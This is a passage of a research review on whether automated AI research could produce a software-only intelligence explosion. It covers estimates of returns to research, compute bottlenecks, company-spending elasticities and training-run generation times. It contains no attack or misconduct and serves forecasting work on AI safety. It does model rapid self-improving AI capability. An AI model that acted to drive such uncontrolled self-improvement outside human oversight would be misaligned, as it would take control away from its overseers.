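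Davidson and colleagues reply that the dampening does not prevent an explosion if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, because the list of human tasks then shrinks before those tasks can hold growth back for long. Tadepalli's capability condition defines "fast enough" for software alone. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, the share of tasks that only people can do has to fall by at least 24% if σ is 0.61, or by at least half if σ is 0. He estimates from the time horizon that the share falls by about 60%, which would be fast enough in either case if the time horizon is a good guide to which research tasks AI can do.

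### Where the models agree and differ

In all these models, full automation does not guarantee an explosion, and Tadepalli and Davidson and colleagues show that one could begin while people were still doing some of the work.

Tadepalli puts AI close to the threshold, while Cunningham and colleagues put it well below, but their results are about different times. Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if recent trends continued and AI took over nearly all the work. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's contribution so far is enough to sustain acceleration. The loop could be too weak now and strong enough later. Both calibrations infer the returns to research from the historical ratio of software progress to research effort, which each puts at about 1. If that ratio is misleading, both results are wrong in the same direction.

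The main disagreement is over whether the work left to people imposes a ceiling. It imposes none in the 13% result, but in Tadepalli's model it imposes one that rises steadily as software improves. That steady rise is an extrapolation, and it would fail if the last human tasks differed in kind from those AI had already taken over. Cunningham and colleagues avoid predicting this by measuring how much AI adds to research, though such a measurement can detect only the bottlenecks present at the time. They suggest a randomised trial to test how much researchers' productivity rises with extra AI capability. An AI company could run one by giving some teams a new model a few weeks before the others.

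## What past software progress says about returns to research

Researchers estimate r by dividing how fast software has improved by how fast research effort has grown. To measure software progress, they pick a fixed result, such as a score on a test, and track how much less compute developers need to reach it each year. To measure effort, they usually count people or papers.

The division gives r because, in the growth model, when efficiency and effort both grow at steady percentage rates, the extra effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of ideas. This means λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so λ/β, or r, equals efficiency growth divided by effort growth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the naive method and consider it suitable for rough estimates. It can be inaccurate when growth has not been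 steady. For example, if a field has only recently started hiring faster, software progress has not yet caught up with the larger workforce, and the ratio comes out too low.

### A worked estimate

Tadepalli used this method to get his efficiency return of 1.07. He measures growth in log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. Efficiency grows by 0.92 log points a year, doubling every 9.0 months, and staff numbers at leading AI companies grow by 0.86, doubling every 9.7 months. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives 1.07.

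The 0.92 is a weighted average of four rates:

- Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated from the prices of open-weight models that the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions falls 3.2-fold a year. They had already removed the effect of cheaper hardware. This is 1.17 log points, and Tadepalli gives it half the weight.
- Across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the pretraining compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, or 0.99 log points a year.
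- The compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy halved every 9 months, or 0.92 log points a year.
- Improvements to language models that help equally at every scale of training added only 0.09 log points a year.

The last three share the other half of the weight equally. Leaving out the fourth rate would raise r to 1.26, and using only the first would raise it to 1.36. The choice of weights can therefore change r by several times the 0.07 gap between the estimate and the threshold.

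### Estimates from different fields

The best data come from computer chess. Developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, estimate how much each update improves its play, and Erdil and colleagues converted those gains into savings in computing time. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could still be above 1.

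Epoch AI also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming (a method of optimisation) and programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems, a type of logic problem. For each field, it had only an average rate of progress over several years, and it measured effort by the number of authors publishing relevant work. All four median estimates of returns are above 1, but none significantly. Epoch AI puts more weight on the chess result because the chess data are better, although chess programs are less like modern AI systems than language models are.

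Forethought raised these results to allow for kinds of progress they leave out, which gave a best guess of 1 to 4. It then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 because past research benefited from growing computing power. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later produced the estimates for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning that Chan and colleagues averaged. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden also made an estimate from computer vision.

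| Study | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Includes 1 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 | Includes 1 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.1 | Includes 1 |
| Forethought | AI software, with growing compute | None given | 1–4 (judgement) |
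| Forethought | AI software, with fixed chips | None given | 0.5–2 (judgement) |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 (90%) |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

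Most of the central values are above 1, but only two of the ranges exclude values below 1. Forethought's range of 1 to 4 is a judgement, and Ho and Whitfill's range for language models excludes them only narrowly. The estimates in the table are also not fully independent. Forethought took its figures for individual fields from Epoch AI's work, Ho is an author of two of the studies, and Tadepalli's average includes a rate from computer vision.

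The data are also too thin to test the growth model. Its equation has three unknowns, so Erdil and colleagues calculate that estimating them takes at least four data points, and more if progress is noisy. A single average growth rate can give a rough value for r but cannot separate λ from β, so the λ of 1.40 behind Chan and colleagues' 17-month timetable is much less secure than the r of 1.39. Erdil and colleagues also report that often no measure of research effort predicts software progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. The data therefore offer little help in choosing the right measure of effort, though this does not mean research is useless.

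### How fast software is improving

Sources disagree most about the rate of software progress. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year for the fall in compute needed to reach a given capability. Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI and found that both main methods of estimating this rate have serious weaknesses.

One way to measure software progress is to choose a level of capability and look for models that reach it with less and less training compute. Few models are close enough in capability to compare, so the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a more than 200-million-fold gain in training efficiency.

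The other method is to fit a statistical model to the compute, capability and release date of many AI models. Ho and his colleagues did this in 2024, but assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill argues that this assumption could make their estimate too high or too low, and that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of what they estimated.

Ho collected rates of software progress from two studies he co-wrote, from Scher, and from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The table shows the r that each rate would imply if research effort grew by 0.86 log points a year, Tadepalli's figure.

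| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, 2026 | 2.5-fold | 1.5–7.5 | 1.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5–64 | 1.3 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2–40 | 1.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2–50 | 2.1 |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 2–50 | 2.7 |
| Scher, 2025 | 16-fold | 2–200 | 3.2 |

Scher's range accompanies a slightly higher overall guess of 20-fold. *From AGI to ASI* cites the 6-fold figure. Even a 2-fold gain, the low end of Ho's own range, would give an r of 0.8, and the high end would give 4.5.

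The two estimates from 2026 differ partly because they measure different kinds of software progress. Tadepalli gives most weight to the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance. Ho includes post-training and better training data, which he thinks may account for most software progress. But dividing his broader rate by staff growth alone may make r too high. AI companies also spend billions of dollars on data produced by outside suppliers, whose workers are not included in staff counts and whose work may have grown faster than the companies' own staff.

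Measurements of progress within a single field can differ enough to move the estimated returns to research across the threshold. According to Forethought, OpenAI found that the training efficiency of image classifiers doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, while Epoch AI found that it doubled every 9 months between 2012 and 2022. If research effort grew at the same rate in both cases, replacing 9 months with 16 would lower the vision estimate from 1.4 to about 0.8.

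### Which way the errors run

Poor measures of research effort can push r in either direction. Tadepalli counts staff at leading AI companies, but he reports that the number of research and engineering staff across the whole sector grows much more slowly, by about 23% a year. Dividing his efficiency rate by that rate would give an r of 4.4 instead of 1.07. The narrow count leaves out academics and others whose ideas the leading companies use, while the broad one includes many people who contribute little to the most advanced models. Author counts have the same problem because they depend on which neighbouring fields are included. Headcounts can also overstate the growth of effort if new researchers are less productive than existing ones, which would make r too low.

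The difference between training and inference efficiency could also raise or lower the estimate of r. The two rates in Tadepalli's average are reassuringly close, at 0.99 log points a year for pretraining and 1.17 for inference, but the inference rate comes from a small number of open models over less than two years. The price of running a model at a fixed capability has fallen much faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the task. Using that figure would make r too high, because it includes cheaper hardware and changes in pricing, and because companies can also lower running costs by using more compute for training. Tadepalli cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times as much training compute cuts the compute needed to run a model about tenfold, but a company with a fixed stock of chips could not keep increasing its training compute in this way.

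Leaving out post-training makes estimates of r too low. Ho reports that early reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, were roughly ten times as compute-efficient on some science and mathematics tests. Forethought guesses that including post-training and other gains that multiply with better training algorithms could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that counting new capabilities that efficiency measures miss could raise it by a similar amount. Ho also warns that software progress may have sped up only recently, in which case researchers should not combine his tenfold rate with older data on research effort.

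Some of the measured progress may not be real, which would make estimates of r too high. Developers can use distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. If researchers count only the smaller model's compute, they record a huge efficiency gain that depended on training the larger model first. Companies may also train models to do well on particular tests without making them equally better at other work, though Ho thinks this calls for only a small correction.

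Growth in computing power probably makes estimates of r too high, and this is the most important bias for the software-only hypothesis. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5-fold a year, or 1.6 log points, nearly twice as fast as staff numbers. Larger experiments may have helped researchers find better algorithms, and some improvements work much better in larger training runs. Dividing software progress by staff growth attributes all of those gains to the staff.

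One way to correct for this is to count compute as part of research effort. Tadepalli gives an alternative measure of effort, based on Ho and Whitfill's figures, that puts about two thirds of the weight on compute and one third on staff. This measure grows by 1.15 log points a year, which would lower his estimate of r from 1.07 to 0.80. Even 0.80 would be too high if the stock of chips were fixed, because it is the return from doubling researchers and compute together.

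Evidence on whether recent software has worked better at larger scales is inconclusive. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* tests whether extra training compute raised scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, more in later models than in models from late 2022 to late 2023. The estimated gain is larger in every later period, but none of the differences is statistically significant.

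Ho thinks faster software progress makes an explosion more likely than earlier estimates implied, while the contribution of growing compute makes it less likely. He is unsure of the net effect, but after reviewing the evidence he considers an explosion less likely than he did before. He does not think limits on compute rule one out.

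## Whether a fixed supply of chips would stall research

AI researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method will work. They train models with it and look at the results, which takes chips. If a company's stock of chips never grew, even millions of automated researchers could run only a limited number of experiments at a time. They could choose and design each experiment better, but once they were doing that as well as possible, extra thinking would add little. Progress would then slow, because each new improvement would take more experiments to find than the last.

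In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this the best objection to a software-only explosion. It fits what developers report. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

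### How a shortage of compute sets a ceiling

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the constant-elasticity production function. Davidson applies it to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour, human or automated. All three equal 1 today. The weight α is the importance of compute relative to labour. The exponent ρ equals (σ−1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, so ρ is negative whenever σ is below 1.

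If ρ is negative and labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero. With compute fixed at 1, Y then approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, this limit is 2^5, so progress can never be more than 32 times as fast as today. With ρ = −0.4, the limit is 2^2.5, or about 5.7 times. The table shows how quickly progress would approach these limits.

| Research labour compared with today | Pace at ρ = −0.4 | Pace at ρ = −0.2 | Pace at ρ = 0 |
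|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times as much | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times as much | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

Chan and colleagues think one company could go from thousands of human researchers to the equivalent of millions. That would multiply labour about a thousandfold and make progress about 5, 10 or 32 times as fast, depending on ρ.

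The value of −0.4 comes from a 2014 study of American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval, which estimated σ between labour and capital at 0.7. Researchers at Epoch AI argued that if AI research were similar, a software-only explosion would stall before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson reports that economists' other estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings of roughly 2 to 100.

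The ceiling also depends on α, the weight of compute in AI research. Davidson sets α at one half and treats it as less important than ρ, but Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate it at about two thirds. At a ρ of −0.2, that would lower the ceiling from 32 to less than 8.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, partly because economists' estimates are unreliable for this purpose. Such estimates are hard to make even for factories. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust a ceiling of 5.7, but it does not show that the true ceiling is higher.

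Estimates over longer periods also tend to give a ρ closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that when firms gain extra workers, a lack of equipment holds them back at first, but they later find production methods that make better use of the workers. Davidson expects fast-thinking AI systems to reorganise research in this way within days or weeks. In principle, enough of them could even replace an experiment by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their own reasoning, though he accepts that this would never be practical. However, finding methods that need fewer experiments might itself take experiments, and not all of those could be sped up.

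The economic data also cover changes in the number of workers, whereas an explosion would make researchers smarter and faster too. Davidson cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best rather than its median one. Their median answer was six times, which is above the 5.7 ceiling. The survey was small and asked for guesses, but if the median is even roughly right, a ρ of −0.4 is too low.

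Better software also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. A sceptic can answer that experiments are informative only if they are close enough in size to the largest training runs, for example if they use 1% as much compute. Better algorithms do not increase the number of these experiments, because a company would use the same algorithms to make its largest models more capable. The company could avoid this limit for a while by using better algorithms to train its models with less compute instead of making them more capable.

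Davidson replies that if the sceptic's argument were right, algorithmic progress would have slowed over the past decade, but it has not. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over that period, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen. Henry Josephson of the University of Chicago disputes this interpretation in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). He points out that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of Nvidia's H100 chips, far more compute than researchers had a few years ago. He suspects that such experiments are large enough to reveal which ideas will work at the frontier. On his account, useful experiments have had to grow, but more slowly than the largest runs.

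Davidson also finds the ceilings hard to believe. A ceiling of 5.7 would mean that trillions of superhuman researchers could not improve AI software even six times as fast as people do now. When he asked AI researchers what they would do with unlimited labour, their options included running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and optimising every piece of code. A washing-machine factory would gain much less from such measures. He considers ceilings below 10 implausible and doubts those below 30. These are judgements, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply defend a low ceiling.

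His last reply is that AI could improve in several ways, so the objection succeeds only if a shortage of compute would stall all of them. Researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, build better scaffolding or have models generate useful training data. But for the reply to work, a method that needs little compute would also have to improve AI a great deal, and nobody knows how much any of these would.

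Davidson concludes that compute is unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. The limit to early stages matters because, with a thousand times as much labour, a ρ of −0.2 already makes progress a third as fast as a ρ of 0 would.

### Whether compute or labour should already have hit a limit

A commenter on the forum version of Davidson's essay, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, argued that the past 13 years contradict a low ρ, which would mean that compute and labour are poor substitutes. In that time, compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and the labour devoted to frontier AI by only three or four. If ρ were low, labour should have become the limit long ago, and extra compute should have been almost useless. Companies should also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute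 as chips got cheaper, but they have not.

Another commenter replied that prices could explain much of this. Compute has become far cheaper while wages have risen, so companies would buy more compute per researcher even if it were a fairly poor substitute for labour. It is therefore hard to infer much about substitution from a change in the ratio of compute to labour without knowing how their relative price changed.

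Davidson accepted the original argument against the simple version of the formula, but thought it was weaker if K stands for the number of near-frontier experiments. He guessed that this number had fallen slightly over a decade, while effective labour, adjusted for duplicated work, had grown perhaps tenfold. With a ρ of −0.4, experiments would then become scarcer but extra researchers would still be of some use, which is roughly what companies seem to find.

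The first commenter also offered a thought experiment against the near-frontier version. Suppose OpenAI kept its chips but replaced its staff with people who thought ten times more slowly, the best of whom were only as good as its current median employee. Its progress would probably be much slower, perhaps ten times slower. If so, it would be a strange coincidence for better researchers to stop speeding up progress at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff. Davidson said this was probably the strongest argument against that version. A defender could answer that the slow staff would have more chips than they could use, whereas real researchers keep asking for more, which suggests that compute is already scarce.

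### What company spending reveals

To answer the question about prices, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the behaviour of AI companies. Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, they estimated staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips, and the compute used for training and research.

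Whitfill and Wu assume that companies buy the cheapest mix of staff and compute that gets the research done. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to staff, a company should then use about σ% more compute per employee. This let them estimate σ as the slope of a line relating compute per employee to relative prices, after adjusting for lasting differences between companies.

The raw-compute version of the estimate treats research compute itself as the input and gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which means that thinking and compute are good substitutes. The frontier-experiment version instead counts how many frontier-size experiments the research compute could run, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

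The results differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as one would expect if compute can replace staff. But a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive relative to staff, because training runs grew faster than chip prices fell. Companies still devoted a growing share of spending to these experiments, which suggests that staff could not replace them.

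Several other checks gave the same contrast:

| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but the σ of 0.89 in the last row is below 1, so even the raw-compute version does not always rule out a ceiling. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would cap research at about 300 times today's pace.

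Both versions have serious weaknesses. Whitfill and Wu had no data series for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Josh You's estimate for the same company and year implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. If the ratio was wrong but constant, the raw-compute result would still hold. The frontier-experiment version is more fragile, because a constant ratio means that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. The same training figures also appear on both sides of its equation, so the estimate depends on how staff numbers moved with prices at a given level of training compute. The raw-compute version uses better data, but its result changed when training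 compute was taken into account, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

Whitfill and Wu also work out what an explosion would require under full automation on fixed chips. In terms of the returns to research effort, r, and the idea-difficulty parameter, β, the conditions are:

- **σ above 1:** r must be above 1, as in the standard growth model.
- **σ exactly 1:** r must be above 1 divided by labour's weight. The threshold is 2 with equal weights and 3 if compute has two thirds of the weight. All of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r are below 2.
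- **σ below 1:** β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion on their own.

These conditions assume that better software produces more researchers but not more experiments. If each doubling of software quality doubled both, total research effort would double too, and the threshold would return to an r of 1 regardless of σ. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, software gains cannot increase the number of experiments. Chan and colleagues therefore call the evidence on compute mixed and say too little is known about whether experiments have to grow this way.

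### Whether the biggest advances needed scale

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They removed or replaced parts of a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text with the same accuracy. Most individual changes gave less than a twofold gain. Together, the changes made the model 7.9 times as efficient as the older design it was compared with, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

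Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains when they compared designs at different scales. Before 2017 many language models were LSTMs, which read text one word at a time. Nearly all models since then have been transformers, which process all the words in a passage at once. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating this widening gap to typical amounts of training compute in 2023, they estimated that the switch to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. The Chinchilla rebalancing, which gave models more training data relative to their size, cut it by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain that they could reconstruct.

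A few ideas may account for most of the measured progress, and their value grew because companies kept training larger models. The measured rate of progress therefore depends heavily on the baseline. By one calculation, recent transformers that use only part of their network for each word improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but show no yearly improvement relative to ordinary transformers of the same size, because they are always twice as efficient. With a fixed stock of chips, a company would keep its existing gains, but they would stop growing by themselves.

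The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute, as Epoch AI's essay points out, and the largest model in these scaling tests had only 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. They ran no experiments on training data and did not study post-training. Ho notes that AI capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

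A University of Chicago study, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It divided inventions into those that help at every scale and those whose main benefits need large amounts of compute. From the original papers, it estimated that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50. Rotary position embeddings, which tell a model where each word is in a passage, cut it by a factor of only 1.7, and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, cut it by about the same amount.

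They then tested several inventions on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Sparse attention, which relates each word to only some of the earlier ones, was about half as efficient as the baseline in the smaller model but almost broke even in the larger one. A researcher who had tested it only on the smaller model would have rejected it. But the tests never reached a size at which the scale-dependent inventions helped. The combined gain from inventions meant to help at every scale also fell, from 3.5 times in the smaller model to 1.8 times in the larger, so the two categories are not entirely distinct.

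Josephson, who co-wrote the study, estimates that scale-dependent inventions account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain, and concludes that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate them. The study, however, classifies inventions by where their benefits appear, and notes that researchers may first discover them in small experiments. The base version of the transformer, for example, took 3.3×10^18 operations to train, according to Sanderson and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues' typical training budget for 2023 was enough compute for about 4,000 runs of that size.

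*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute their inventors used. Half of them would have been possible under a cap set at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100 chips. The other half may include the most valuable innovations.

Barnett also found that the compute used to develop the more resource-intensive innovations doubled each year. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, so by this rough comparison experiments were shrinking relative to those runs. This is evidence against the frontier-experiment version of Whitfill and Wu's model, in which experiments have to keep pace with the largest runs. It does not show how much smaller experiments could become and still be informative.

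### Ways to get by with less compute

Automated researchers could try to predict the results of large training runs from small ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, and that more research might improve these predictions. But the predictions can be wrong. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues used small models to work out how developers should divide extra compute between a larger model and more training data, and recommended too little data, an error that the Chinchilla rebalancing later corrected. Gundlach and colleagues report that later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models and partly to mistakes in the analysis. At 2023 budgets, following the old advice would have wasted nearly three quarters of the compute. More careful analysis could have prevented some of this error, but researchers needed larger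 experiments to discover it.

Other improvements need hardly any training experiments. FlashAttention rearranges how a chip moves data while it runs a transformer, without changing what the transformer computes. Engineers can check that the output is the same and time the run. In Sanderson and colleagues' tests, it cut the training time of the larger model from 484 minutes to 320. Automated researchers could look for many more improvements of this kind, but the chip's maximum speed limits how much faster each piece of code can get.

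DeepSeek-V3 shows how much a company with restricted access to advanced chips can achieve. Its final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on faster chips for Meta's Llama 3.1, and the model performed about as well as Llama 3.1 or better. But Josephson observes that the most important techniques behind DeepSeek-V3 work best at large scale, so the model is stronger evidence that a company can do more with a fixed stock of chips than that it doesn't need large training runs.

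A software-only explosion would require researchers to keep finding improvements that work at the existing scale. In Epoch AI's essay, Ho considers whether these could be a few ideas that become very powerful at today's scale or many that help at any scale. He suspects that both kinds are hard to find, because otherwise people would have found them already. He admits that this argument is weaker if the researchers are an enormous workforce of AI systems cleverer than any human researcher. It may also apply less to training data, since better practice tasks for reinforcement learning might produce large gains without larger training runs.

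### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers can learn little more from existing data and should run experiments on AI research itself. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how many software improvements each finds. If those with a tenth of the compute did almost as well, thinking would be a good substitute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu also hope to use randomised trials to measure σ.

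Ho and Whitfill's second proposal is to take algorithms that work in small training runs and test them in progressively larger ones. The more often the small-run results held at larger scales, the less a company would need near-frontier experiments. Ho and Whitfill would also vary algorithms and training data separately to measure how much each contributes to software progress. Observational studies cannot do this because researchers don't control what developers change. These experiments would not remove the need for a better model of the research process. Testing whether an algorithm works at the frontier also requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

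## Training time and improvements that skip pretraining

After experiments show that an idea works, the company still has to build it into the models that do the research. If the idea changes pretraining, the company has to train a new model from scratch, and its automated researchers don't benefit until the run is finished. Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most significant slow step in AI research, and they say there is no direct evidence on how much such steps would limit an explosion. Researchers have instead calculated how long the delay might be and measured how much developers gain from changes that need no new pretraining.

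### How long a training run should last

Epoch AI found that the time developers spend training frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. A company that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or wait and start with better algorithms and chips. Epoch calculated that waiting is the better choice if a run would otherwise last more than about nine months, a limit that developers would reach around 2027 if the trend continued.

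In the simplest version of this trade-off, the best length for a training run, in years, is 1 divided by the annual growth rate of training efficiency in log points. Epoch AI assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips give 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year. Together these give a growth rate of 1.40 log points, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. With a fixed stock of chips, only algorithmic improvement contributes, and the best length is about 11 months. If automated researchers then made software progress ten times as fast, it would drop to about 33 days.

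A company would have a reason to shorten its training runs as progress sped up, because a long run would be out of date before it finished. But a run a tenth as long on the same chips uses a tenth as much compute.

### Generation time and Ord's theorem

The standard growth equation leaves out this delay and treats progress as continuous, with every gain immediately speeding up the search for the next one. In Ord's alternative, capability rises in steps, one for each trip round the loop, and the time each trip takes is the generation time. He compares this to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone, so the volume steps up about every tenth of a second.

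Suppose the generation time is always three months and each round raises capability from A to A + A². If capability starts at 1, it is 2 after three months, then 6, then 42, and 1,806 at the end of the first year. Three months later it is about 3.3 million. Capability grows far faster than exponentially but stays finite at every date, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. In the continuous version of the equation, capability reaches infinity after three months, when the stepwise version has reached 2.

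Shortening the rounds does not change this if they can never go below some minimum length. Ord proves that capability becomes infinite by a definite date only if two conditions both hold:

- **Zeno condition:** The generation times add up to a finite total, so infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
- **Boundlessness condition:** The gains in capability add up to an infinite total.

Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, meet the Zeno condition because they total two years. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, do not, because their sum grows without limit, though very slowly. The boundlessness condition is much easier to meet. Adding 1 to capability in every round is enough, and so is adding 1/n in round n.

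Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. If the nth generation takes time 1/n, there is no singularity even if each generation multiplies capability by 2^A. Shortening the times slightly, to 1/n^1.01, is enough to produce a singularity even if each generation adds only 1/n to capability.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero, so he expects the acceleration to end when the loop cannot get any shorter. If each round still improved capability by the same proportion, growth would then be exponential. It could still be very fast; for example, a steady tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress at the human-only pace every year. Growth would eventually slow as AI systems approached some limit on capability.

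People who measure progress usually report doubling times, so they could easily miss the point at which acceleration ends. A loop that takes one month and doubles capability has the same doubling time as a loop that takes two months and quadruples it. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

### Using efficiency to save time

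With a fixed stock of chips, a company can shorten a training run by using less compute. Suppose each generation of AI researchers makes training four times as efficient. A run as long as the last one would give the next model four times the last model's effective training compute (chip time multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms), while a run half as long would give it twice as much.

Suppose the first training run takes three months and the company makes each later run half as long as the one before. The next two runs take 1.5 and 0.75 months, and all the runs together take less than six months, however many there are. The table compares this with a case in which no run can take less than two weeks. It includes only training time. This assumes that the researchers find each improvement while the previous run is under way.

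| Training run | Months it takes, no minimum | Month it finishes | Months it takes, two-week minimum | Month it finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Second | 1.50 | 4.50 | 1.50 | 4.50 |
| Third | 0.75 | 5.25 | 0.75 | 5.25 |
| Fourth | 0.38 | 5.63 | 0.46 | 5.71 |
| Fifth | 0.19 | 5.81 | 0.46 | 6.17 |
| Tenth | 0.01 | 5.99 | 0.46 | 8.47 |

With no minimum run length, effective training compute doubles with each run and becomes infinite at month six. With the minimum, the company can't shorten its runs any further after the fourth, so it puts the whole fourfold gain into capability. Effective compute then quadruples every two weeks, which is extremely fast, but the growth rate no longer increases. Both cases assume that the researchers keep finding fourfold gains, even when they have two weeks to look instead of three months. If ideas got harder to find faster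 than the workforce improved, the gains would shrink regardless of run length.

A shorter run produces a less capable model. In this example, the second model gets twice the effective compute of the first instead of four times. The company still progresses faster, reaching four times the original effective compute at month 5.25 and 16 times before month six. If every run took three months, it would reach those levels at months six and nine.

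### Davidson's estimates of the delay

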